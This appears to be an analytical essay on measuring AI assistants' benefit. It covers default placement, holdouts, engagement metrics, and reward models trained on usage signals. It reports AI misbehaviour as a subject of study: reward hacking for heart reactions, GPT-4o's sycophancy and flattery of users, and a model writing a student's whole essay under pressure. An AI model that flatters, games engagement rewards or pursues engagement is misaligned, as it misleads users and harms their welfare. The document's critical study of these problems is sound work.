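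Researchers can test for some of these problems. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a four-week experiment in early 2024 in which Alibaba randomly chose 2,895 of 5,940 new customer-service agents to receive an assistant that suggested replies. About 18% of the agents who received it never used a suggestion, and their results showed no significant change. If having the assistant on screen had distracted people, the effect might have shown up in this group. Because the test looked only at agents who never used the tool, it couldn't detect whether a notification made regular users more active.

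### People who looked for it and people who didn't

The 3.8 minutes applies only to the 52% of customers whom the default moved. People who would have turned the assistant on themselves may have more use for it. The company could measure both effects by adding a holdout:

| Group | Share using the assistant | Average time saved, compared with the holdout |
|---|---|---|
| Holdout | 0% | n/a |
| Off by default | 18% | 2.7 minutes a week |
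| On by default | 70% | 4.7 minutes a week |

In this example, people who turn the assistant on themselves save 15 minutes a week (2.7 / 0.18), while those moved by the default save 3.8 minutes a week. A company with only the holdout and the default-on group would get an average of 6.7 minutes per user. This average fairly describes its current users, but it would badly overstate the gain from making the assistant the default for similar customers who now have to turn it on.

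*Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior* (Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment that a Sacramento electricity company ran between 2011 and 2013. The experiment tested a price plan that made electricity much more expensive from 4 to 7 p.m. on 12 days each summer and slightly cheaper the rest of the time. About 20% of households joined when they had to opt in, and over 95% stayed when the company enrolled them. During the expensive hours, households that opted in cut their use by 0.664 kilowatt-hours per hour. Those on the plan only because of the default cut theirs by 0.233, just over a third as much.

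Automatic enrolment still saved more electricity in total. Averaged over everyone in each group, including households not on the plan, use fell by 0.299 kilowatt-hours with automatic enrolment and 0.130 with opt-in. So a default can be worthwhile even if the people who enrol only because of it respond weakly. These are savings for the electricity system, though, and Fowlie and colleagues caution against treating even lower bills as a measure of benefit to customers, who may have put up with uncomfortably hot homes to reduce them.

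The company also phoned the opt-in households and left notices on their doors, but sent the other group only letters and a reminder card. If the calls led some households to save electricity without joining the plan, the 0.233 figure is too low.

People who use an AI assistant only because it is on by default could gain more from it than people who sought it out. Someone who doesn't know what an assistant can do won't look for one, but may have the most to gain from having it switched on. The only way to find out is to measure the two groups separately.

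Even then, the average for people moved by the default can be positive even if the effects on them differ widely. Of the 52 customers in every 100 whom the default moved, 12 who always meant to turn the assistant on might save 20 minutes each, while the other 40 lose a minute each dismissing it. The net saving is 200 minutes, so the average is again 3.8 minutes, although most of these customers would be slightly worse off.

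### Checking the finished work

The Alibaba experiment measured whether customers came back within three days with the same problem, because saving time helps little if somebody has to redo the work. Giving agents the assistant reduced the time they took to identify a problem by 7.9% and raised customer ratings by 0.04 points on a 5-point scale. The estimated effects of using it in every chat were roughly four times as large. But customers came back just as often, which ratings alone would not have shown. The assistant therefore made the service quicker and slightly more pleasant without resolving more problems.

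Programming is harder to check because AI changes which tasks people do and what they produce. In the trial that METR began in August 2025, some developers said the quality of their finished work depended on whether they could use AI, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. Some worked on another task while an AI agent was running, so they struggled to say how long either had taken. Others were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If researchers compare only the times for finished tasks, they miss differences in quality and the unfinished tasks. They could instead count everything a developer completes in a month and have it graded by someone who doesn't know which work involved AI.

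A sensible outcome measure can also miss a real benefit. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, found that time in meetings didn't fall. The researchers hypothesize that automatic summaries may have made meetings more useful, so people moved more work into them instead of holding fewer. Testing this would require looking at what the meetings achieved.

### Which usage metrics a default inflates most

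Most companies will keep reporting usage, so this ranking lists the figures from easiest to hardest to inflate by making an assistant the default.

| Rank | Metric | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Impressions | The company can put the feature on every screen, and people needn't do anything |
| 2 | Monthly active users | One contact a month is enough, and it may be accidental |
| 3 | Seats | Somebody has to approve the spending, but usually not the user, and a bundle can add seats automatically |
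| 4 | Unprompted returns | People have to come back by themselves, though the default affects which assistant is closest to hand |
| 5 | Reactivation after removal | Doing nothing now leaves people without the assistant, so only those who act count |
| 6 | Payment by the user | People give up money as well as effort, provided the assistant is sold separately |

Payment is among the metrics that are hardest to inflate only when someone actively decides to pay, so automatic renewals don't qualify. These metrics also tend to undercount the people who benefit, because many people helped by a free assistant would never pay for one.

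Unprompted returns are the hardest usage measure to interpret. They exclude visits that follow a notification, and they reflect whatever people care about, including things an evaluator wouldn't think to measure. That makes them the best routine evidence for the view that usage reveals benefit. But people also come back when the first answer failed. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta predicts whether someone will start a new session with its assistant within six hours. The paper acknowledges that this measure doesn't separate people who return because the assistant was useful from those who return because it wasn't. A company could improve the measure by counting returns with a new task separately from returns with the same question.

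Employers can inflate the number of prompts, even though prompts also look deliberate. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies a Chinese medical-device company where only 14.8% of eligible staff tried an internal assistant in its first month. The company then required about 5,000 employees to send it at least 200 queries a month, with fines for repeatedly missing the target. Many more people tried it, but 31% of the queries were repeats or had nothing to do with work, and 12% of users sent exactly 200.

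The company later lowered the target to 100, at different times in different branches. Gong and colleagues estimate that the lower target reduced queries by 30% and that about 90% of the drop was in repeated or off-task queries. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%. The branches did not switch at random, but their sales had followed similar trends beforehand, which makes it more likely that the lower target caused the rise. A requirement puts much more pressure on users than a default does, but a manager who watched only the query count would still have thought the change had made things worse.

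### Scoring conversations instead of counting them

Some researchers are trying to evaluate how assistants affect people without using engagement. The broadest attempt so far is the *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, released in October 2026 by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues. They turned 26 existing and newly submitted benchmarks into 809 specific behaviours to look for. Of these, 460 are helpful, such as encouraging people to think through a decision, and 349 are harmful, such as excessive flattery.

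For each behaviour, an AI model writes scenarios about a teenager and an adult. Another model plays the user for up to six messages and pushes the assistant towards failure at planned points. A third model labels whether the behaviour occurred in the conversation. Across 48,540 conversations, the ten assistants showed the helpful behaviours in 68.7% of tests and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1%.

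The models did worst on learning, where they avoided harmful behaviour in only 16.3% of tests. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked for a thesis statement and an outline. Claude Sonnet 5 first asked for the student's own ideas but eventually wrote the whole essay under pressure. A usage log would record this as a successful request, and the student might well come back.

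The assistants also invited the user to continue the conversation in all but 1.7% of the relevant tests. Such invitations could raise message counts. Users probably welcome some of them, such as an offer to check a calculation, but a pass-or-fail score doesn't distinguish these from the rest.

Making an assistant the default can't raise its ImpactBench score, which is an advantage over usage metrics. But the benchmark tests how the assistant behaves, not what happens to users afterwards. A user may ignore good advice, or learn a lot from an essay the assistant wrote. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say their failure rates don't estimate how often the failures occur in ordinary use, because the simulated users were trying to cause them. Six messages are also too few to show whether someone becomes dependent or loses a skill.

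The scoring is reasonably reliable, but people disagree about what it should reward. The AI judge matched the majority of human experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. On four behaviours that several experts rated, pairs of experts agreed only 44% to 73% of the time, least often on how to support learning.

The benchmark doesn't compare having an assistant with not having one, so it can't replace a holdout, but it could help researchers decide what to test. For example, a company could give a random half of its student users a version that asks for their ideas before drafting, then compare how well the two halves write without AI.

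### Cost, time and disagreement about benefit

Detecting a small time saving can require a large experiment. Suppose the time people spend on the relevant work has a standard deviation of 60 minutes a week. An experiment would need about 14,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an average saving of 2 minutes at the usual 5% significance threshold. The guidelines for AI trials recommend a stricter 0.5% threshold for new claims, which raises the number to about 24,000 per group. For a company with 100 million users, the two groups together would be about one user in 2,000. A firm with 1,000 employees could reliably detect only a saving of at least 11 minutes or so a week, even at the 5% threshold, so it would do better to rely on larger studies or grade a sample of finished work.

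Even companies with enough users can run only a limited number of experiments at once. At Meta, each experiment takes seven days, and teams can usually settle only a few of the comparisons they want from it. Li and colleagues therefore built a system that predicts the results from a fixed set of conversations. In eight later experiments, it predicted 58 of the 68 significant changes in engagement, all in the right direction, but another 17 of its 75 predicted changes did not turn out to be significant. Li and colleagues warn that "Engagement is not user welfare", but companies could use the same method with a better target. They could run a few experiments that directly measure finished work or people's informed choices, then check which easier-to-collect measures predict the results.

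Some effects take longer to appear than any of these experiments last. An assistant might save time for a month but weaken people's skills over two years, or seem useless until they learn how to use it. To measure such effects, a company could keep a small group without the assistant and test the skills of both groups, without AI, every few months. Keeping the same version of the assistant throughout, as the guidelines recommend, makes the result easier to interpret, but that version may be out of date before a long study ends. If the assistant is updated during the study, the results reflect what customers experience but don't show which version caused an effect.

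Long holdouts are also hard on the people who benefit most, as METR found when developers refused to work without AI. Higher pay and shorter experiments may help. METR is also considering assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI. This would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join. A randomised default largely avoids this problem, because anyone who needs the assistant can turn it on and still be counted in their original group. However, it can't measure how much those people gain, so their refusal to work without the assistant remains important evidence.

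The hardest objection is that nobody can define benefit exactly. One person wants to finish sooner, another wants to learn, and a third enjoys the conversation. Active choice solves part of this problem, because people can weigh for themselves the effects they can see. For effects they can't see, evaluators have to choose what to measure, and they should do so before looking at the results. They also need to report each outcome separately, as the Alibaba study did. In that study, replies were faster and ratings improved, but repeat contacts did not change. Combining these outcomes into one score would have required deciding how much each mattered, and a customer whose problem remained unsolved might disagree with that decision.

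## Training models on usage signals

Companies also train models on data about how people use the assistant, or use that data to choose which version to release. Misleading data can do more harm here than on an earnings call, where it misinforms investors, because it can make the assistant worse for everyone who uses it.

### From a conversation to a new model

Suppose someone asks an assistant at noon how to descale a kettle, reads the answer and closes the app. At three o'clock they open it again. A company can turn that afternoon into training data in four steps:

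1. The product logs the conversation and what the user did afterwards.
2. The company attaches a label to the answer. If it is interested in returns within six hours, this answer gets a 1. An answer after which the user stayed away gets a 0.
3. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the label from the conversation alone. It can then score answers that no user has seen.
4. The company uses the scores to change the assistant. In reinforcement learning, the assistant writes several answers to a request, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. More cautiously, the company can score several finished versions and run an A/B test on the best ones, giving different versions to random groups of users.

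The label records that the person came back, but not whether the advice worked. They may even have opened the phone's preinstalled assistant by accident while holding down the power button.

The system that Li and colleagues built at Meta follows these steps, but uses the scores only to choose between versions. Its classifier, which serves as the reward model, predicts whether a user will return within six hours. Each new version of the assistant answers the same 4,832 requests, which an AI judge picked from real conversations at points where a strong and a weak assistant would probably differ. The classifier scores the answers, and a formula converts the difference between the new version's average score and the current version's into a predicted change in engagement over seven days. Staff use these predictions to decide which checkpoints (versions saved during training) and system prompts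 (standing instructions to the assistant) to test live.

The score isn't a training reward, so its errors don't directly shape the assistant's answers. But a version that scores badly may never reach users. Li and colleagues give the example of a version that helps a small group of people without changing total engagement much.

On its own, the classifier failed badly when the two versions differed in general capability. In the final set of experiments, 31 of its 32 definite predictions about such pairs were in the wrong direction. The main fix was to add to the formula which version belonged to a more capable class of model. All 33 of the corrected system's definite predictions were right.

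So two measures of engagement with the same product gave opposite results. A more capable assistant might finish a task in one visit, so that people return less that afternoon but more over the week. Or the classifier may have misjudged answers unlike those in its training data. Either way, a team that trained only on six-hour returns could have lowered the weekly engagement it hoped to raise.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that neither target is user welfare, and that tuning a system towards engagement can reward needlessly long interactions. They don't measure welfare, so their results can't show how often the versions that raised engagement also helped people.

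### Training on heart reactions

Another group at Meta trained a model directly on a usage signal, the heart emoji that people can attach to an answer from the Meta AI chatbot (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). They trained a reward model on a million answers to predict which would get a heart, then combined it with two others that scored helpfulness and safety. For each request, the assistant wrote four answers, and the researchers trained it towards the best-scoring one.

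A live test compared three versions of the assistant that differed only in how much weight training gave to users' heart reactions. With at least a million prompts per version, a small weight raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7% and a larger one raised it by 28%. Users give hearts to only about one answer in a thousand, so a 28% increase means roughly three more hearts per 10,000 answers.

The other scores fell, with helpfulness dropping further as the weight on hearts rose and safety dropping in both versions. The assistant became more bubbly, and when the researchers optimized too hard for hearts, it started ending conversations with "Bye! Sending Love!" People often leave a heart as they say goodbye, so this was an easy way to earn one. The reward model also gave lower scores to justified refusals, since few people send a heart to an assistant that has just refused their request.

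Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. Each increase of ten percentage points in the share of answers a person gave hearts to on their first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. This is a reasonable check when people are free to stop using the chatbot. But if it is built into an app they open every day, some will remain active whatever they think of its answers. The link between ratings and retention will then look weaker than it is, and a company might discard a good signal.

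### What a default adds

Suppose a company tests two models on 1,000 tasks, one for each user, and every task is eventually solved:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved in one message | 800 | 500 |
| Tasks that need more messages | 200, with two each | 500, with three each |
| Total messages | 1,200 | 2,000 |

Model A is plainly better, because people get the same results with less effort. If the company counts messages, B wins by two-thirds.

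Departures could correct this mistake. Suppose half of B's 1,000 users would rather do their tasks elsewhere, and they send as many messages as the other half. If they all leave, B's total falls to 1,000 messages, which is lower than A's. But if B is the default and only 60% of those 500 people consider leaving, 300 go and 700 stay. B's total is then 1,400, still higher than A's. Of those messages, 400 come from the 200 people who would be better off elsewhere but never considered leaving, and they still count in B's favour.

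A count can also leave out successes. Li and colleagues excluded single-message conversations when they chose their test requests, because these have no later point at which to compare assistants. In the example, that rule would remove 80% of A's conversations and half of B's. The remaining conversations may be the hardest ones, but a test built from them gives little evidence of how well an assistant handles requests it can settle at once.

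Defaults also make harm harder to detect in an A/B test. Suppose a new model makes 10% of users want to leave. If everyone is attentive, retention falls by 10 percentage points, but if only 60% are attentive, it falls by 6. Detecting the smaller fall takes about 2.8 times as many people as detecting the full one, and if only 30% are attentive, it takes about 11 times as many. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run a test that large, but it would first have to suspect that its usual test was too small. The search-engine experiment suggests this worry is realistic, because people who tried Bing with its results reversed were only slightly less likely to keep it.

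Making an assistant's button more prominent can raise usage even if the model hasn't improved. If a company enlarges the button in the same month that it introduces a new model, and conversations double, it can't tell from the log how much each change contributed. An A/B test of the old and new models isolates the model's effect, provided both groups see the same button.

Training data can mix up the two causes even without a launch. Suppose a company pools 1,000 conversations from a separate chatbot app with 1,000 from a messaging app's search bar. Within six hours, 300 people return to the chatbot app and 600 return to the messaging app, because they use its search bar to find their friends. If answers in the search bar happen to be shorter, the reward model can improve its predictions by scoring short answers highly, even though answer length didn't cause anyone to return. An assistant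 trained on those scores will learn to be brief in both apps. Engineers could reduce the problem by including the app as an input to the reward model, or by comparing answers only within the same app.

Training data should arguably include conversations with people who have the assistant by default. People who seek out an assistant are probably keener on AI than most and may ask different things of it, so a model trained only on their conversations could be worse for everyone else. But the company has to be able to tell people who came back for the assistant from people who came back for something else.

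No published study appears to have isolated the effect of defaults on training. The mechanisms described here follow from how the training methods work, but the size of their effects is unknown. A company could measure the effect of defaults by training one reward model on data from people who turned the assistant on and another on data from people who left it on. It could then use each reward model to train a copy of the same assistant and compare the two copies on finished work.

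### When people choose a product and still overuse it

Engagement can also mislead when nobody has set a default. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare online platforms to a party host. A guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, and the host, who wants the guest to be happy, refills it, though the guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

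Their model is about people working through a stream of posts or videos, and it divides each person into two selves. The considered self weighs what an item is worth against other uses of the time. The impulsive self just reaches for the next item. Let *b* be the average value of an item while the considered self is still interested, and *W* the value of the time it takes. After each item, there is a chance *q* that the considered self is still interested and a chance *p* that the impulsive self carries on regardless. Then, for someone who visits:

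Average items viewed = 1 / (1 − *q*) + *p* / (1 − *p*)

Average benefit = (*b* − *W*) / (1 − *q*) − *pW* / (1 − *p*)

In each formula, the first part covers the time when the person wants to be there, and the second covers the time after they would have liked to stop. Take *b* = 3, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, and let the platform make its content harder to put down:

| Chance of carrying on by impulse (*p*) | Items viewed per visit | Benefit per visit |
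|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 4 |
| 50% | 3 | 3 |
| 75% | 5 | 1 |
| 80% | 6 | 0 |
| 85% | 0, because the person stops visiting | 0 |

Engagement triples while the benefit falls to zero, and then the person suddenly quits. A platform that sees only the middle column would think it was doing well until the last row. Longer visits can also mean that people benefit more. If *p* stays at zero and better content raises *q* to 0.75, people view four items and gain 8. They would also view four items if *q* stayed at 0.5 and *p* rose to two-thirds, but they would gain only 2.

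Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, the most engaging content can differ from the most beneficial content for only two reasons. The more engaging content may be harder to stop using, or it may hold people's interest for longer while giving them less per item. Their example of the second reason is a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. Model B has the same fault, and this may be the more common problem for an assistant that people use for work, since people rarely find work tasks hard to stop. If no content is very hard to stop using and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit.

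This problem is different from the default problem. A screen that asks people whether they want the assistant would help someone who has perfect self-control but has never thought about the assistant on their phone. It might not help someone who pays for a chatbot every month and still chats with it long after they meant to go to bed, because they would say yes.

The two can make each other worse, though. In the model, the considered self decides whether to visit at all, so the platform can tell from a fall in visitors that long visits aren't a good sign. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest watching for such a fall. A default that put people in front of the content anyway would remove this warning. In the last row of the table, people would then view 7.7 items on average and lose 1.7 per visit, and the platform's engagement figures would keep rising. The researchers make a similar point about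 videos embedded in other sites, where people can't refuse before they start.

### Longer chats and returning users

Chai, an app for chatting with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters, openly made engagement its goal in 2023. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on users' behaviour. The chatbot, which was not retrained, wrote four replies to each message, and the user got the one the reward model scored highest. The best version of this method made conversations up to 70% longer.

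In a 30-day test with new users, the researchers compared three reward models, each predicting a different label. The first predicted whether the user would keep chatting, the second whether they would accept a reply without pressing the button for a new one, and the third whether they would do both.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
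|---|---|---|
| The user goes on chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Training for longer conversations did make them longer, but training to avoid replies that people rejected seems to have kept about twice as many extra users. The retention figures have margins of error of roughly 4.5 points either way, so the gap between the first two rows is clearer than the gap between the last two. Requests for a new reply may have been the better signal because they are complaints about one particular answer, while sending another message can mean almost anything.

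Irvine and colleagues treat engagement as the natural goal for a chatbot meant to entertain, which is more defensible than doing so for an assistant meant to finish tasks. They did not measure whether users were glad to have spent the extra time. They found that a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%, so a model can appear less engaging because its servers are slow.

*Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) reports a similar split among users of Microsoft's earlier chatbot Zo. The people with the longest conversations had fewer sessions, while those with the most sessions had shorter conversations. These are correlations, and may only reflect differences between users, such as how much free time they have at once. But a company that wanted more "engagement" from Zo would first have had to decide whether that meant longer conversations or more sessions.

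### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it too agreeable. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. At the time, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to ChatGPT's memory and to how recent its data was. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened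 the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

OpenAI says that ratings can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift toward flattery. It describes this as an early assessment and doesn't report retraining the model without the ratings, so it is unclear how much of the flattery they caused.

The checks before launch failed too. OpenAI's standard test results looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

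The A/B tests were a weak check on the training because they relied partly on the same evidence. OpenAI says such tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well in a test that counts them. An independent check would have needed a measure that training hadn't rewarded, such as whether the model corrected a user who was wrong.

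Journalists have since described a larger role for return visits. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, compare the company's changes to turning a dial that unsettled some users' minds. Their article, first published in the New York Times, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. On this account, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns, but managers overruled it when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, The Decoder's summary of the same reporting, adds that daily and weekly return rates had become the main measures of success. OpenAI's own accounts mention usage patterns but don't single out returns.

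Most people who use ChatGPT sought it out, so default placement does not explain this episode. The episode shows that usage signals can mislead even when people chose the product.

It also shows that many people wanted the model. Fortune (2026) reported in February that OpenAI was about to retire GPT-4o, that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it every day, and that some of them were protesting, partly because its successor seemed cold. Fortune estimates that 0.1% is about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users, but Sensor Tower's estimate of 440 million daily users would make it 440,000. Staying with an older model and protesting its removal is much stronger evidence of preference than a thumbs-up, and more deliberate than the thoughtless snacking in the potato-chip example. Neither these users' loyalty nor OpenAI's embarrassment shows whether the model was good for them.

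### What companies say they optimise for

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It also said it would treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests looked good. By August 2025 it was putting more weight on whether people had done what they came for, though it still tracked how often they returned.

Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a rating given seconds after a flattering answer. But if a company measures it by whether users return over several months, the company is again relying on a figure that can rise just because the assistant is the default.

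OpenAI also began reminding people to take a break during long sessions, with one button to keep chatting and another to say that the chat had been helpful. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms can learn from such breaks. If many people leave as soon as a reminder appears, they were probably continuing on impulse. If nearly everyone continues, the long sessions are more likely to be worth their time. OpenAI could publish the share of people who leave after a reminder for each type of conversation, which would be better evidence of benefit than session length.

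For business readers, OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* instead presents record numbers of daily and weekly users as a success and describes plans to show clearly labelled ads to people who are deciding what to buy. Both messages can be true, since a useful product attracts users. But advertising gives a company a reason to want people to visit more often, even when one visit would have been enough.

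Meta's researchers say explicitly that they target hearts in one paper and return visits in the other. Both teams recommend using these signals alongside other checks. Han and colleagues say that their score would overemphasize a positive tone if used alone, and Li and colleagues want people to decide what to launch.

### The case for usage signals

A company that ignored usage would have to rely on benchmarks and paid raters, which also have limitations. Han and colleagues point out that raters follow guidelines written by researchers and may not share the priorities of the people who use the product. A rater can also judge whether a recipe is clear, but not whether it worked for the person who cooked it.

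OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and that real use reveals problems with tone and style that its own evaluations miss. The GPT-4o episode supports this. Ratings probably helped cause the model's flattery, but user feedback was also one of the signals OpenAI monitored after the launch, and within about two days the company could see that the model wasn't behaving as it should.

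Usage signals can also predict how people will react to a model before its release. Across ten versions of Meta's assistant that the researchers had not trained on hearts, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. This shows that a usage signal can reliably predict the same signal later, but not that it can predict anything else.

Some signals are much more closely tied to results. When a programmer accepts a suggested edit, the edit becomes part of the work, and the company can check whether the program still passes its tests and whether the edit is still there a week later. Making the assistant the default affects these measures less than it affects message counts, because the programmer has to keep and use the code. Acceptance alone is weaker evidence, since people may accept an edit with one keystroke and rewrite it five minutes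 later. Code that passes its tests can also still be hard to maintain.

In Chai's results, the label tied to a specific failure, a rejected reply, also predicted who would stay better than the label for any further message did. So the most useful signals probably record what happened to a particular answer. Companies can check these signals against the outcome measures and holdouts they need anyway to find out whether the assistant helps.

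### Engagement targets as a conflict of interest

If a company earns more when people stay longer, better measurement may not be enough. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) argues that some developers should be held to the standards of a fiduciary. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, makes decisions on another person's behalf and must put that person's interests first. The argument rests on three features of long-term use: the developer controls how the assistant behaves, users can't inspect its training, and they come to rely on it because its design presents it as acting for them. Lange thinks a general-purpose assistant can meet this standard after months of ordinary use, once someone has customised it and told it a lot about themselves.

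Lange treats three kinds of metric differently:

- Signals that track benefit create no conflict, and loyalty to users requires developers to optimise for them.
- Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect substitute, so relying on them is first of all a question of competence. It becomes disloyal if a developer knows that the ratings mislead and leaves the fault alone because fixing it would cost engagement.
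- Engagement metrics tied to retention or revenue are a conflict of interest, because they give the developer a stake of its own in how the assistant responds.

On this view, the conflict of interest is wrong even if nobody suffers. A trustee who invests a client's money in a business she profits from has broken her duty even if the investment does well. Under the same rule, regulators would not have to prove that a particular design harmed a particular person, which is hard when the harm builds up over months.

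Developers would have to eliminate the conflict if they could, and otherwise neutralise it, for example by separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that design the assistant's behaviour, recording the reasons for each decision, and letting outsiders review the training. If neither worked, they would have to stop the activity that causes the conflict. Lange expects neutralising the conflict to be harder than in financial advice, where a commission is separate from the advice, because training may maximise the engagement metric itself.

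That describes some systems better than others. Han and colleagues put a usage signal into the training reward, whereas Li and colleagues used theirs to choose which versions to test, a step a company could more easily hand to an independent team. The legal argument is also open to dispute. Lange acknowledges that some scholars see fiduciary duties as ordinary contract terms, and that critics of earlier proposals for digital platforms doubted that anyone could enforce such duties on that scale. These critics also feared that the label would discourage stronger regulation.

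The proposal has a gap when the assistant is the default. Its duties of loyalty depend on reliance, so they might not cover people who have barely noticed the assistant on their phones, although those people's behaviour still goes into the logs. Separating the growth and training teams wouldn't fully solve this either. When the growth team switches the assistant on for another 50 million people, it changes whose behaviour the training team learns from, even if the two teams never speak. The training team would need to know how each person came to have the assistant to interpret their return visits.
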